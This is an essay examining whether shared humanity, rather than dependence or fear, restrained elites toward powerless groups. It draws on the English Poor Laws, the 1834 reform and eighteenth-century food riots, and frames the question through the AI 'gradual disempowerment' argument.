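# Whether shared humanity ever restrained elites toward displaced and powerless groups

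## What would it mean for shared humanity to restrain the powerful?

In most societies a few people have controlled the land, money, offices and soldiers, and everyone else has lived on terms those few could change. Historians, philosophers and sociologists disagree about why the powerful sometimes kept the weak alive at their own expense and at other times let them starve or drove them off their land. One explanation is that a landlord or minister who saw people like himself in distress felt for them and could not bring himself to abandon them. Another is that poor people were useful because they dug, wove, paid taxes and fought, so a ruler who let them die had fewer labourers and soldiers.

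Both explanations predict much the same conduct while a group remains useful, so the informative cases are those in which the powerful had little need of a group or no longer needed it. Well-documented cases from British and imperial history include the English Poor Laws, which taxed property to support the destitute; the Highland Clearances, in which Scottish landlords removed tenants to make way for sheep; the famines in Ireland and India under British rule; and the taking of land and labour in the colonies. The British campaign against the slave trade is informative for a different reason, since cruelty was profitable there.

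The same dispute now underlies an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have suited people tolerably well because they could not run without them. People steer these institutions on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the institutions need their work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may be the larger one. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend, and they pay those wages because they need workers.

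States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. On a reading the paper takes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, this need pushed governments toward public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and must consider the risk of revolt. "Rentier states", which rely more on oil or similar revenue than on taxes, hint at what happens when the need weakens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the upper class, and have less reason to listen to anyone else.

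If AI systems take over the work, the administration and the fighting, people lose this hold on all their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any machine revolt. The worry has since reached general readers. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robotics, ranked it with engineered pandemics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress.

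The argument rests on rulers' need for people, and it leaves open how much compassion contributed. If rulers protected people almost entirely because they needed them, people who had already become unnecessary would lose little more by having rulers who were not human. If compassion also protected people, sometimes after rulers had stopped needing them, then transferring power to AI systems removes a second safeguard. In an intermediate case, a few human owners of AI stop needing everyone else, and their compassion would be almost the only safeguard left.

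Kulveit and colleagues remark that the effect of human participation is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen its absence. This is true of whole societies, but particular groups have lost their usefulness to the people above them many times, and we have records of what happened to them next.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that rules of justice, by which he meant chiefly property and the keeping of promises, exist because they are useful to people who can help and hurt one another. As an extreme case, he imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. They would hold their possessions by our permission, and our "compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on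 what we did to them.

Hume followed the thought experiment with a real example. Europeans, he wrote, felt so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they imagined themselves in just this position, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In his example, then, compassion failed as well as justice. He gave no evidence for this, so the remark can't settle what happened in the history of empire, but it states the pessimistic hypothesis exactly. He also thought that people extend justice to strangers as dealing with them becomes more advantageous, so when moral concern widens, the cause may be self-interest rather than greater compassion.

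### Elites, displaced groups and restraint

Here, the elite are the people who control land, capital, offices or armed force. Sociologists sometimes use a much narrower definition. In *Elite Perceptions of the Poor*, a plan for comparative research in countries from Brazil to Bangladesh, De Swaan, Manor and colleagues (2000) proposed as a rule of thumb the top tenth of one per cent on at least two of three scales: power, property and prestige. That suits a study of national leaders, but it would leave out parish ratepayers and frontier settlers, who helped decide whether particular neighbours ate or kept their fields despite ranking low nationally. Elites also have divided interests, as De Swaan and colleagues stress, so a claim such as "the elite needed their labour" will often be true of employers but not of the rest of the elite.

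A displaced group is one whose labour, land rights or political weight the elite no longer needs or has taken away. Restraint means help given, or harm not done, beyond what the elite's own interest required. Most of the difficulty lies in judging what that interest required. A farmer who feeds his labourers through the winter because he will need them at harvest is not showing restraint in this sense, but he shows some if he keeps feeding them after buying a reaping machine that does their work.

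Shared humanity is the recognition that another person is a human being like oneself, together with the sympathy or sense of duty that may follow. Someone can recognise a victim as human without feeling either, or feel strongly and still not act. Dependence is the elite's need for a group's labour, taxes, military service or consent. Dependence and sympathy overlap in practice, because a government depends on its soldiers, and soldiers who see a crowd as people like themselves may refuse to fire on it.

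### Why a powerful person might help

Suppose a landowner buys grain for his district in a bad year. He may care that people are hungry. He may want labourers fit to work in spring, or fear a riot, or fear that fever will follow the hunger and spread to his own household. He may also care about his reputation, about being the sort of man who gives, or about the state of his soul. People get fed this year whatever his motive, but his motive affects whether he will do it again next year, because each one fails under different conditions. He stops needing the labourers when a machine or cheaper workers can replace them. He stops fearing the poor when they can no longer hurt anyone. If he gives for his reputation, he can stop when nobody is looking, and he may not feel sympathy for people he never sees.

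De Swaan and colleagues built their research plan around elites' need for the poor and fear of them. They expected elites to consider improving the lives of the poor more readily when the poor looked threatening (through contagion, crime, revolt or migration) or useful (as workers, recruits, consumers or voters). They expected inaction where the poor had little effect on the elite either way, which is a bleak forecast for any displaced group in that position. Besides self-interest, they thought, an elite had to believe that remedies existed and that it bore some responsibility for the poor. They also allowed that compassion made collective action much easier.

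Interviews with elites partly support this scheme. *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites*, by Reis, draws on a survey and in-depth interviews. It reports that members of the Brazilian elite saw that poverty caused problems for the rich and believed that effective remedies existed, but did not think it was their own responsibility to act. Recognising their self-interest was apparently not enough to give them a sense of duty.

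The national elite of Bangladesh provides a contrast. According to *Elite Perceptions of Poverty*, its members lived at a distance from the poor, felt no threat from them and thought them generally deserving. They favoured education and "increasing awareness" over direct public action, and their kindly view of the poor may not have made such action a high priority. But that view also came with little of the fear that can lead to repression. Even where fear appears to have led to relief, a frightened elite can spend the same money on police. Both studies, however, record what people told interviewers, which is weaker evidence than what they paid for.

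Concern for one's own virtue or reputation is the motive most easily confused with sympathy, because it too can lead people to make sacrifices. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), concluded that British abolitionists acted less from concern for foreigners than from a religious and political drive to rid their own society of corruption. Governments can also act out of concern for their reputation. The study *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind* attributes Britain's relatively costly intervention against the Barbary pirates of North Africa, who traded in Christian European slaves, to Britain's wish to answer moral criticism and look consistent with its professed principles.

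Such motives can do great good, but they count as shared humanity only to the extent that they include concern for the victims. One rough test is whether the helper would have been satisfied if the gift had been made, the sin confessed or the critics silenced while the victims went on suffering.

### Four questions for each case

Historians can establish the circumstances in which a landlord acted more easily than what he felt, which no document can prove conclusively. Answering four questions about those circumstances narrows down what he might have felt.

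- Did the elite need the group? The answer is less obvious than it looks. De Swaan and colleagues cite a line of research in which the unemployed poor remain useful to employers, as a reserve of labour that holds down wages and disciplines those who have jobs. A historian who says that nobody needed a group has to rule this out.
- Did the elite fear the group? Riots, epidemics, crime and votes all count, and so does timing. Relief that arrives just after a riot and goes to the riotous districts, when quieter ones are hungrier, looks like the price of order.
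- What did help cost, and who paid? Relief from a surplus asks little of the giver, and relief at someone else's expense asks nothing.
- How near or similar were the victims? Distance, language, religion, class and race all bear on whether the powerful saw people like themselves.

Kaufmann and Pape set a strict standard for what counts as a costly moral action. The policy must have an explicit moral justification and must, on balance, harm the material interests of the citizens who adopt it, in wealth, lives or security. Many or most of those citizens should know about this harm. The main political groups, above all the policy's keenest supporters, must bear some of the loss. If a small faction shifts the whole loss to others, Kaufmann and Pape call that a hijacking of the state.

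Few policies meet this standard. It excludes the American liberation of occupied countries in the Second World War, because the United States had its own security at stake. Foreign aid qualifies when it is "untied", meaning the donor expects little commercial benefit, but untied aid from OECD countries averaged only 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. The standard concerns foreign policy, but it could also be applied to a poor rate or a famine budget.

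The answers matter most in combination. An act is evidence for sympathy to the extent that it would be surprising if nobody had felt any. Even without sympathy, an elite might help a useful workforce or a dangerous mob, or make a small gift in front of an admiring public. When an elite neither needs nor fears a group but still sacrifices a great deal to keep it alive, dependence and fear can't explain the help, and reputation is a less plausible motive because most people can earn a good name with less. Such help is the strongest evidence for sympathy that the historical record can provide, but it isn't proof. A person who believes that his soul is at stake may also sacrifice almost anything, and distinguishing that motive from sympathy takes other evidence, such as private letters, help given in secret, or attention to whether the help worked.

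By the same reasoning, the strongest evidence against such restraint is a case where an elite let people die once it had no use for them, even though they lived close by, shared its language and religion, and needed help it could easily afford. Fellow feeling would then have failed under conditions that favoured it. An elite's failure to help distant strangers when help was very expensive is much weaker evidence.

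### What the method can miss

Elites often have mixed motives. De Swaan and colleagues treat factual beliefs, moral judgements and interests as inseparable in how elites see the poor, and suggest that some of the beliefs may be self-serving. A landlord who wants his tenants' land can sincerely persuade himself that emigration will benefit them. A reformer who pities paupers may tell an assembly of taxpayers that relief prevents riots, because that argument is likely to win votes. Speeches are therefore poor evidence of either selfish or compassionate motives, and when need, fear and pity all favoured relief, we cannot tell how much pity contributed.

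Inaction is also hard to interpret. Members of an elite may do nothing because they don't care, because they believe no remedy works, or because they suspect their neighbours won't contribute. A compulsory tax solves the last problem by making everyone pay, but then we can't tell from the tax receipts who would have paid willingly.

A harder problem is that cruelties that never happened leave no record. An eviction produces a court order and sometimes a crowd, but a landlord who decides against evicting may leave no sign of having considered it. In *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), the political scientist Scott Straus similarly complains that much research on genocide explains when regimes kill civilians on a large scale but neglects the "negative cases", where mass killing was about as likely but did not happen. A history assembled from famines, clearances and massacres has the same bias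 and will tend to make restraint look rarer than it was, though nobody can say by how much.

Restraint may have reduced the harm even in disasters it failed to prevent. Suppose a famine killed one million people but would have killed two million without relief. Historians would record the million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, but not the million people whom relief saved. Sympathy could have saved all of those people and still have been far too weak to protect the population that relied on it. To estimate its effect, historians have to compare the famine with a neighbouring district, or with an earlier famine under a different policy, but those places and years usually also differ in harvests, prices and disease.

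## Why did English property owners pay to keep the poor alive?

For more than two centuries, English law made the property owners of each parish pay to maintain neighbours who could not support themselves. A parish was the district of one church, often a single village, and the smallest unit of local government. Parliament passed the main acts in 1597–98 and 1601, at the end of a century in which the real wages of labourers and craftsmen fell by about 60%, according to the economic historian George Boyer. The Crown had also dissolved the monasteries, religious guilds, almshouses and hospitals that used to help the poor. Then four consecutive bad harvests brought famine conditions in 1595–98. Boyer thinks Parliament wanted both to prevent starvation and to keep order.

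### How the Old Poor Law worked

Overseers of the poor, who were usually small property owners themselves, collected a compulsory property tax called the poor rate. They had to use the money to set able-bodied adults to work, apprentice poor children, and give "competent sums of money" to people too old or infirm to work. County magistrates supervised the overseers. Many parishes were slow to comply. Perhaps a third were collecting rates regularly by 1660, and all of them were by 1700.

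Each person belonged to one parish, their "settlement". Under an act of 1662, a parish could remove a newcomer within forty days if they seemed likely to need relief. Boyer reports that parishes used this power mostly against single women, older workers and men with large families, the people most likely to cost money. The duty was therefore to fellow parishioners, and overseers could send away a stranger who was just as hungry. But parishes also supported some outsiders, who made up more than 16% of the people on relief in 1803, according to *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013).

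In the seventeenth century most recipients of poor relief were elderly people, widows with young children, and orphans. Weekly pensions took about two-thirds of the money, and the rest went on short-term help, often to men who were ill or out of work. After 1750 men of working age made up a growing share of recipients, especially in the rural south and east. In May 1795 magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Other places used similar scales, usually only while food was expensive. Many southern parishes also paid a regular allowance to labourers with four or more young children, and supported farm workers through the winter.

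In 1783–85 parishes spent about £2 million a year on poor relief, more than half of what Great Britain spent on its armed forces in 1788. Boyer's figures for England and Wales, which use Peter Lindert's estimates of relief as a share of national income, show that spending rose and then fell.

| Year | Relief as % of GDP | Real relief per head of population (1803 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 1.0 | 46 |
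| 1776 | 1.6 | 64 |
| 1803 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 1813 | 2.6 | 92 |
| 1821 | 2.7 | 114 |
| 1831 | 2.0 | 108 |
| 1841 | 1.1 | 62 |
| 1851 | 1.1 | 68 |

Other European countries had poor relief too, but it was less reliable and mostly smaller. In *The Old Poor Law*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2009) cite an estimate that England spent eight times as much per head as France on the eve of the French Revolution. Boyer, following Lindert, thinks the gap between England and the continent as a whole was fairly small before 1795 and after 1834. On either view, English ratepayers paid far more than their counterparts abroad between those dates, and Boyer explains why without appealing to compassion.

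### Farmers who needed harvest hands

Grain farming takes a lot of labour at harvest and little in winter. A farmer who dismissed his men in November risked losing them to a town before the August harvest. Boyer argues that farmers avoided this by having the parish feed the laid-off men until spring, using other people's money.

In a hypothetical parish, farmers need ten labourers for forty weeks of the year and have no work for them in the other twelve. Each labourer will stay only if he gets £26 over the year. Without poor relief, the farmers must pay the whole £260 themselves, either by keeping the men on through the winter or by raising their summer wages.

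Now suppose the parish gives each man 5 shillings a week for the twelve idle weeks. This is £3 a man, or £30 in all, so the farmers need to pay only £230 in wages to keep the ten men. If the farmers pay 60% of the poor rate, their share of the £30 is £18, and their total bill is £248. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers who hire nobody pay the other £12. The labourers still get £26 each. The overseers record £30 spent on the poor, but the only effect is to move £12 from the other ratepayers to the farmers.

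The farmers gain nothing from this arrangement if they pay the whole rate, because they then save £30 in wages and pay £30 in tax. The arrangement also fails if the other ratepayers can outvote them. Boyer points out that acts of 1782 and 1818 gave people who occupied more property more votes in parish affairs, and that farmers who hired labour therefore dominated most rural parishes.

The geography of relief fits this account fairly well. In 1812 spending per head was highest in the grain counties of the south, at 33 shillings in Sussex and 27 in Berkshire, compared with about 7 in Lancashire. In pasture districts, where animals need tending all year, farmers had no reason to lay men off each winter, and fewer able-bodied labourers drew casual relief. But grain can't be the whole explanation. In the 1830s Durham had a larger share of its land under the plough than Sussex, yet in 1812 it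 spent less than a third as much per head on relief. Only a fifth of Durham's people worked in farming, compared with half in Sussex, so farmers there probably had less influence and labourers had other work available. The historian Steven King prefers a cultural explanation, in which the poor and the officials in different regions had different ideas about what a parish owed.

Boyer claims only that "some share" of the increase in relief after about 1780 was a subsidy to farmers, and his claim concerns relief to men who could work. If subsidizing farmers explained the whole Poor Law, we would expect parishes to have spent little on anyone else.

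### People with no labour to sell

Suppose the invented parish also supports a seventy-year-old widow with a pension of 2 shillings a week. She costs £5 4s. a year, of which the farmers pay a little over £3, and she will never work in their harvest. Real parishes had many such pensioners. Kelly and Ó Gráda report that by the end of the seventeenth century, relief was enough to feed about 5% of the population all year round, and that elderly women were the largest group of recipients. In two very different Suffolk villages, about one parishioner in ten collected a weekly pension.

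These pensions also became more generous. Parishes had wide discretion over how much to pay, so a parish that resented its old people could have kept them on a pittance. In Norfolk the largest dole was sixpence a week in 1600, too little to live on, and a shilling in 1700, which was enough. Real national spending per head rose by 84% between 1696 and 1748–50, and Boyer attributes much of the rise to larger pensions, especially for the elderly. A study of eighteenth-century Dorset and Essex found that parish doles brought old people's standard of living close to what it had been when they worked. All this happened before the great increase in relief to able-bodied labourers, so the pensions can't have been a by-product of the farmers' scheme.

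This looks like the kind of restraint we are looking for, but it also has self-interested explanations, one of which is insurance. In two Bedfordshire communities, up to a third of residents received relief at some point in their lives, so a shopkeeper who paid the rate in his forties might well have imagined himself or his widow living on it later. This explanation works best for small ratepayers and doesn't work for the gentry, who had little reason to expect that they would ever need a parish pension. Kelly and Ó Gráda compared 331 parishes in the 1780s and found that those with more resident gentry per head spent slightly more on the poor, after allowing for local wages and wealth. The effect was small and the data were rough, since they had to use a count of gentry seats from 1700, but it suggests that insurance wasn't the only motive.

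Peter Solar's *Poor relief and English economic development before the industrial revolution* (1995) offers another explanation. As Kelly and Ó Gráda summarise his argument, relief insured people against unemployment and poverty in old age while the economy increasingly needed mobile workers. A young man could leave home to find work, knowing that the parish would look after his parents. A family that could rely on a pension also had less reason to hold on to a small plot of land. Solar noted that the English were "quite easily separated from the land" by Irish or continental standards, which suited landowners who wanted larger farms.

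Solar's argument may explain why England prospered under the Poor Law, but it explains less convincingly why overseers paid. Employers all over the country benefited from a mobile workforce, while the cost of an old woman's pension fell on one village. Purely selfish ratepayers would have left the pensions to neighbouring parishes and still hired workers from those parishes. National law required parishes to provide some relief, but it didn't make them raise the amount.

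We can't tell from parish accounts whether the people who did raise it acted from sympathy, religious duty or custom. Still, they were paying more than they had to for people they did not need. They also knew these people, and lived in places small enough for a ratepayer to see who was going hungry. This nearness may have mattered a great deal, although Kelly and Ó Gráda found only slightly higher spending in smaller parishes, and suggest a different reason for it, which is that people there could more easily tell who was cheating.

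### Fear of fever and fear of riot

An elite may also keep the poor alive to protect itself from disease. Before the twentieth century, most famine victims died of infectious disease, which spread as hungry people travelled in search of work or food. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010), in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, looked for evidence that the rich caught it too. They counted about 12,000 inheritances among unfree tenants on the Bishop of Winchester's manors between 1263 and 1349, and compared them with the royal inquiries that followed the deaths of nobles.

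When real wages fell by 10%, deaths among tenants rose by about 5% that year and by about as much again the next. Deaths among nobles rose by about 9% the following year. The estimate for nobles is imprecise because it uses fewer than fifty years of data, but the delay is what we would expect if epidemics started among the hungry and then spread to the nobles. The English elite therefore had a selfish reason to care about hunger long before England had a poor law.

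The timing of changes in mortality suggests that relief saved lives. Kelly and Ó Gráda examined burials in 404 parishes from 1540 onward and found that years of low wages killed many people in the late sixteenth century but far fewer by the late seventeenth, even though workers were no richer. (In their 2010 draft they estimated that real wages fell by about a third, while in their 2014 article they called living standards "static at best".) Although wages were much higher in London, the link between low wages and deaths persisted there until the middle of the eighteenth century and disappeared only as organised relief developed.

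But the timing doesn't prove it, and some of the evidence fits poorly. In their 2009 paper, Kelly and Ó Gráda found that deaths were no more volatile in northern parishes than in southern ones, which spent much more on relief. They suggest that northerners had other protection, such as steadier farm work, cheap milk, and oats and potatoes that survived bad weather. Relief also failed to prevent two disasters. In 1727–30 about 170,000 more people than usual died, over 3% of the population, and in 1740–42 about 80,000 more died. Parishes in several regions increased their spending both times, but influenza and other diseases seem to have killed many people who were not starving.

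Fear of disorder was a more explicit motive. Sir Matthew Hale, a former Lord Chief Justice, recommended provision for the poor as "Civil Prudence" in a book published in 1683, and warned that where many people were very poor "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". To test whether relief reduced unrest, Greif and Iyigun compared the money available for relief per head in 39 English counties, in six years between 1685 and 1815, with the number of food riots in the years that followed each. Counties with one standard deviation more relief had about half as many riots.

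That effect is large but uncertain. For most years they measure relief by the total local tax, only part of which went to the poor. When they control for nationwide changes over time, the result for the full period is no longer statistically significant. It reappears, at a weaker level of significance, if they leave out the years after 1815. In those later years, counties with more relief had more riots. More relief also went with more protests over land and enclosure in every period they could test. So relief may have eased anger about the price of bread without reconciling people to losing their fields.

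Even if relief did prevent riots, ratepayers may have had other reasons for paying it. Fear of fever and disorder explains extra help in a hungry year and help for young men without work. It does not explain well why a bedridden widow received a shilling a week when harvests were good, since she was unlikely to wander the roads or riot.

### The Swing riots and the reform of 1834

The position of able-bodied labourers changed more than that of the old. In the grain counties of the south, day labourers' real wages fell by about 19% between the late 1760s and 1795, then barely moved for a generation. Women and children lost work as wool spinning and other cottage industries declined. Farmers specialised further in grain, which lengthened the idle winters, and machines began to replace hand threshing, one of the main winter jobs. For much of the year, many villages now had more men than their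 farmers needed.

In 1830 labourers across the south and east broke threshing machines, burned ricks and demanded higher wages. These became known as the Swing riots, after the invented "Captain Swing" whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. If fear were enough to make an elite generous, relief should have increased afterwards. Real spending per head was about 18% higher in the year to March 1831, which included the riots, than in 1826, though two isolated years can't show that the riots caused the increase. The government then appointed a Royal Commission, and within a decade spending had fallen by more than two-fifths.

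In De Swaan and colleagues' theory, too, fear is enough only if an elite also believes in a remedy and accepts responsibility for the poor. Unlike the Brazilian elites Reis studied, English ratepayers were responsible by statute for the poor of their own parish. But by the 1820s many influential people had lost faith in the remedy.

Clark and Page observe in *Welfare reform, 1834* that Smith, Bentham, Malthus and Ricardo had all argued that poor relief had serious social costs and made poverty worse. A parliamentary committee of 1817 said that compulsory relief made labourers less willing to work. Malthus argued that allowances for children encouraged the poor to marry early and have families they could not feed. But in 1800 he conceded that the poor laws had probably done good in the recent scarcity, which had brought Scandinavia close to famine but caused only hardship in England.

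Later research gives these critics limited support. Greif and Iyigun find that relief was associated with slower population growth until around 1800 and faster growth afterwards, so Malthus may have been right about his own day. But Fred Block and Somers, in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, conclude from four decades of scholarship that the Speenhamland policies could not have had the effects critics blamed on them. The critics' belief was also convenient for people who paid the rates. According to an 1834 text that Greif and Iyigun quote, the new law aimed to raise labourers from "idleness, improvidence, and degradation" and to reduce the burden on "the owners of lands and houses".

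Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick wrote the Royal Commission's report, and Parliament adopted much of it in the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834. The act grouped parishes into larger "unions" under three national commissioners. Its guiding principle was less eligibility, the rule that relief must leave a pauper worse off than the poorest independent labourer. The reformers meant to achieve this mainly through the workhouse, where inmates had to work for their keep (Darwen 2026, *Workhouse labour, less eligibility and the new poor law*). Under the "workhouse test", an able-bodied man who asked for money would be offered a place there instead, and officials took a refusal as proof that he wasn't destitute. In 1838 Parliament set up a poor law for Ireland on the same workhouse plan.

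It is partly true that the elite stopped paying once it stopped needing the labourers. But farmers still needed men at harvest, and under Boyer's model they had every reason to keep the old system. He thinks spending fell partly because the act reduced these farmers' power over relief. Control of the money passed to people who depended less on the labourers. A group can therefore be useful to its immediate employers and still lose its protection if those employers no longer control relief.

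### After the cuts

Relief fell from 2.0% of GDP in 1831 to 1.1% in 1841, although the population was growing. In *The New Poor Law and the health of the population*, Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues compared changes in relief spending with death rates in rural England and Wales. A 10% cut in spending went with a 1.5–2% rise in deaths in early childhood. Given the size of the actual cuts, they estimate that the reform raised mortality at ages one to four by 8–10% and shortened rural life expectancy at birth by 2–4%.

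Their study drew on more than 7,700 rural parishes, according to King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025), which names the loss of family allowances as a key factor. *The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality*, an opinion article by Szreter, Mooney and colleagues, uses a broader measure, deaths under the age of ten, and puts the increase at 12.5%, or about 19,000 extra deaths a year in the 307 unions examined. These estimates compare actual deaths with what would have happened without the cuts, so they depend on how well the comparison between places removes other causes of death. If they are roughly right, those who died because of the reform were small children, whose suffering we might expect to arouse the most pity.

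Few people at the time knew this. Szreter and colleagues say that nobody measured the effect, and that contemporaries worried more about the much higher death rates in cities such as Manchester. They also argue that the outcome was predictable, because the reformers deliberately cut allowances for large families, believing that the poor had too many children. Both claims can be true, since the commissioners had no count of the deaths but had taken money from families already close to subsistence.

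After the reform, local boards became much harsher toward men who could work, but they kept paying for people who couldn't. Only about 15% of the paupers officials counted in 1841 were in workhouses, and the rest received help at home. Historians disagree about how many of those helped at home were unemployed men, because many boards evaded the new rules. Old people did better than these men. In much of rural England, a large share of people over seventy still drew a regular payment in the 1840s and 1850s, though it was often too small to live on alone.

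In the 1870s many of them turned against the old as well. The Charity Organization Society, a private body founded in 1869, and the Local Government Board in London campaigned to replace relief at home with the workhouse for all kinds of paupers. The number of people receiving relief at home fell by a third between 1871 and 1876. No new law required this, and Boyer thinks local boards found it hard to resist a policy that was supposed to improve the morals of the poor and lower taxes. Parliament introduced weekly pensions for poor people over seventy in 1908, by which time many working men had the vote.

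## What happened to customary duties toward the poor when markets spread?

Parliament made the poor rate compulsory, but many other duties toward the poor rested on custom. People expected an English farmer to sell grain to his neighbours before selling to a London dealer, and a Highland chief to find land for his clansmen. Historians call this paternalism, a relation in which superiors accept customary duties of care in return for deference and service. These duties cost owners little while they had no better use for their grain and land. As trade grew, owners could earn more by dropping the duties, and their response is evidence of how far they had ever believed in them.

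### Fair prices for bread

In a year of high prices, bread could take more than half of a labouring family's budget. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* (1971), argued that English people judged the grain trade by a "moral economy", a shared belief that custom and the right to subsistence set limits on prices and trade. He was answering historians who treated food riots as an automatic reaction to hunger.

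The belief drew on old market rules. Farmers had to bring their grain in bulk to the local market, and could not sell it in the field or hold it back for a better price. Sales began when a bell rang, and for the first hours only local people could buy, in amounts small enough for the poor to afford. Licensed dealers could buy only after a second bell. In London and many other towns, magistrates also enforced the Assize of Bread, which tied the price or weight of a loaf to the price of wheat. This limited the baker's profit but did not lower the price of wheat.

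By the eighteenth century much of the trade ignored these rules. Large farmers sold by sample, bringing only a handful of grain to market, and the growing cities depended for food on dealers whom the law treated as suspects. But some towns still followed the old rules. In 1795 Preston still reserved the first hour of its market for townspeople. People also remembered the emergency orders of 1586 to 1630, under which magistrates searched barns, sent grain to market and pressed farmers to sell it at a moderate price.

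When magistrates neglected this work, crowds did it themselves. In 1766 weavers and labourers in Gloucestershire went round the farms, mills and shops, sold the food they found at a price they thought fair, and generally gave the owners the money. The sheriff reported that they stole very little. Lacemakers at Honiton in Devon returned the farmers' empty sacks as well as the takings. Rougher crowds smashed mill machinery and threw flour into rivers, and Cornish tin miners went to farmers with a noose and an agreement to sell cheaply.

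### Did magistrates agree with the crowd or fear it?

Some magistrates thought the crowd had a point. When armed colliers came to Nuneaton in September 1766, Sir Richard Newdigate persuaded them to throw away their sticks. He walked with them to the houses of suspected hoarders, let five or six men in to search, and talked the owners into selling the cheese the men found. Army officers disliked being sent against hungry people, and one official called it an "Odious Service". In 1795 soldiers several times supervised forced sales while their officers deliberately ignored it. Sympathy may explain part of this, but the soldiers had to buy food too, and some complained that local relief schemes left them out.

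Magistrates also had good reason to be afraid. Troops could take several days to arrive, and after they left, the magistrate still had to live among people who might burn his barns. In Devon in the 1750s, a crowd announced that it would fix the price of wheat at 4s. 9d. a bushel. Sir George Yonge and two neighbouring landowners sent their own wheat to market. Yonge deliberately priced his a little above the crowd's figure, at 5s. 3d. and 5s. 6d., and warned that he would call in the military if there was unrest.

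The motives are most visible in a private diary that Thompson found. In April 1757 Sherborne in Dorset had its first food riot, and soon afterwards a farmer who had just sold wheat at a very high price received an anonymous letter threatening his barns. The farmer's brother, John Toogood, helped organise the response. The leading residents listed the neediest families, raised about £100, bought wheat at 10 to 12 shillings a bushel and sold it to those families at 8 shillings until the harvest. The town crier announced the scheme and added that anyone who rioted or made threats would go to prison.

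Toogood wrote that he had wanted to "crush this Evil in it's Bud", and the scheme's timing suggests it was meant to keep order. But the money went to the neediest, who were not necessarily the people who had rioted. In a diary meant for his sons, where he had no public to impress, Toogood also advised them never to be the first to raise the price of corn and to show "some Compassion and Charity" to the poor. He seems to have believed in the duty, though it took a riot to make him organise a scheme to fulfil it.

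Thompson thought belief and fear worked together in this way across England. The gentry claimed to rule for the common good, and the crowd held them to it. He compared riots to wars, in which a threat can win more than fighting does if people sometimes carry it out. The riots themselves probably did harm in the short run, because frightened farmers stayed away from market and blocked shipments left other districts short.

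John Bohstedt, in a chapter of *Crowd Actions in Britain and France from the Middle Ages to the Modern World* (2015), counts nearly 700 food riots in England between 1740 and 1801. He concludes that, over the whole period, frequent, disciplined riots won "substantial relief at an acceptable cost in repression", though this is not a measure of how often riots succeeded. The relief included cheap grain bought by subscription and, in larger towns, soup kitchens. In 1766, when Britain was at peace and had soldiers to spare, the government set up a military camp in the west of England, and special courts had rioters hanged. Few people rioted in the scarcities that followed until 1795, when a large war again tied down the army.

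Bohstedt rejects part of Thompson's account. He argues that rioters can't have been defending an older economy against commerce, because England had bought and sold its food through markets for centuries. In his view, they claimed that human need comes before property in an emergency. He also stresses that only some of the poor could make this claim effectively. Most rioters were established craftsmen, miners and labourers in small and medium-sized towns, who knew one another and had dealings with the local gentry. The most desperate people, who were often newcomers, lacked such ties. Farm workers seldom rioted, perhaps because they could lose a yearly contract, a landlord's charity or their claim on the parish. The threat of riot therefore protected some of the neediest people least.

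### Why the bargain ended

Adam Smith and other economists attacked the beliefs on which this bargain rested. They argued that a high price after a bad harvest makes people eat less, so that the grain lasts until the next one, and draws in supplies from districts that have more. In their view, a magistrate who forced the price down might empty the barns by spring. Parliament repealed the main laws against dealers in 1772. Thompson answered that the rationing argument was only an assertion, because poor families gave up everything else before they cut back on bread. He cited a 1796 estimate that the wheat crop had fallen short by less than a quarter while the price had risen by 81%. Still, a humane official could sincerely believe that forcing down the price of bread would lead to famine later in the year.

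The Duke of Portland, the Home Secretary, applied the new doctrine firmly. In 1800 a crowd in Oxford sold some butter at a shilling a pound and gave the money to its owner. The city authorities did not think this justified having cavalry in the town, but Portland called it a "violent and unjustifiable attack on property". The next year he criticized a plan by Cornish farmers to sell food below the market price, which he believed would make the shortage worse.

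By then magistrates also had less to fear. From 1794 farmers and gentlemen's sons formed volunteer cavalry units, which could reach a riot quickly and had little sympathy with people who seized grain. Cities such as Manchester drew food from a hundred miles away or more, and a riot there could send the dealers elsewhere. Bohstedt thinks magistrates gained both a stronger motive to suppress riots and the means to do it. Since belief in the duty and fear of the crowd weakened in the same years, we can't tell from the end of the bargain which had mattered more.

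### Scott and Popkin on landlords and peasants

Scholars of Southeast Asia have argued over a similar question. James Scott, a political scientist, based *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) on Vietnam and Burma under colonial rule. He thought that farmers living close to starvation care more about surviving the worst year than about their average income. The New York Review of Books summarised his view as a shared "subsistence ethic" that gave every villager a right to a bare livelihood, which landlords and other patrons had to respect. According to *James Scott*, a summary of his ideas, patrons owed the poor protection and subsistence in return for labour and loyalty.

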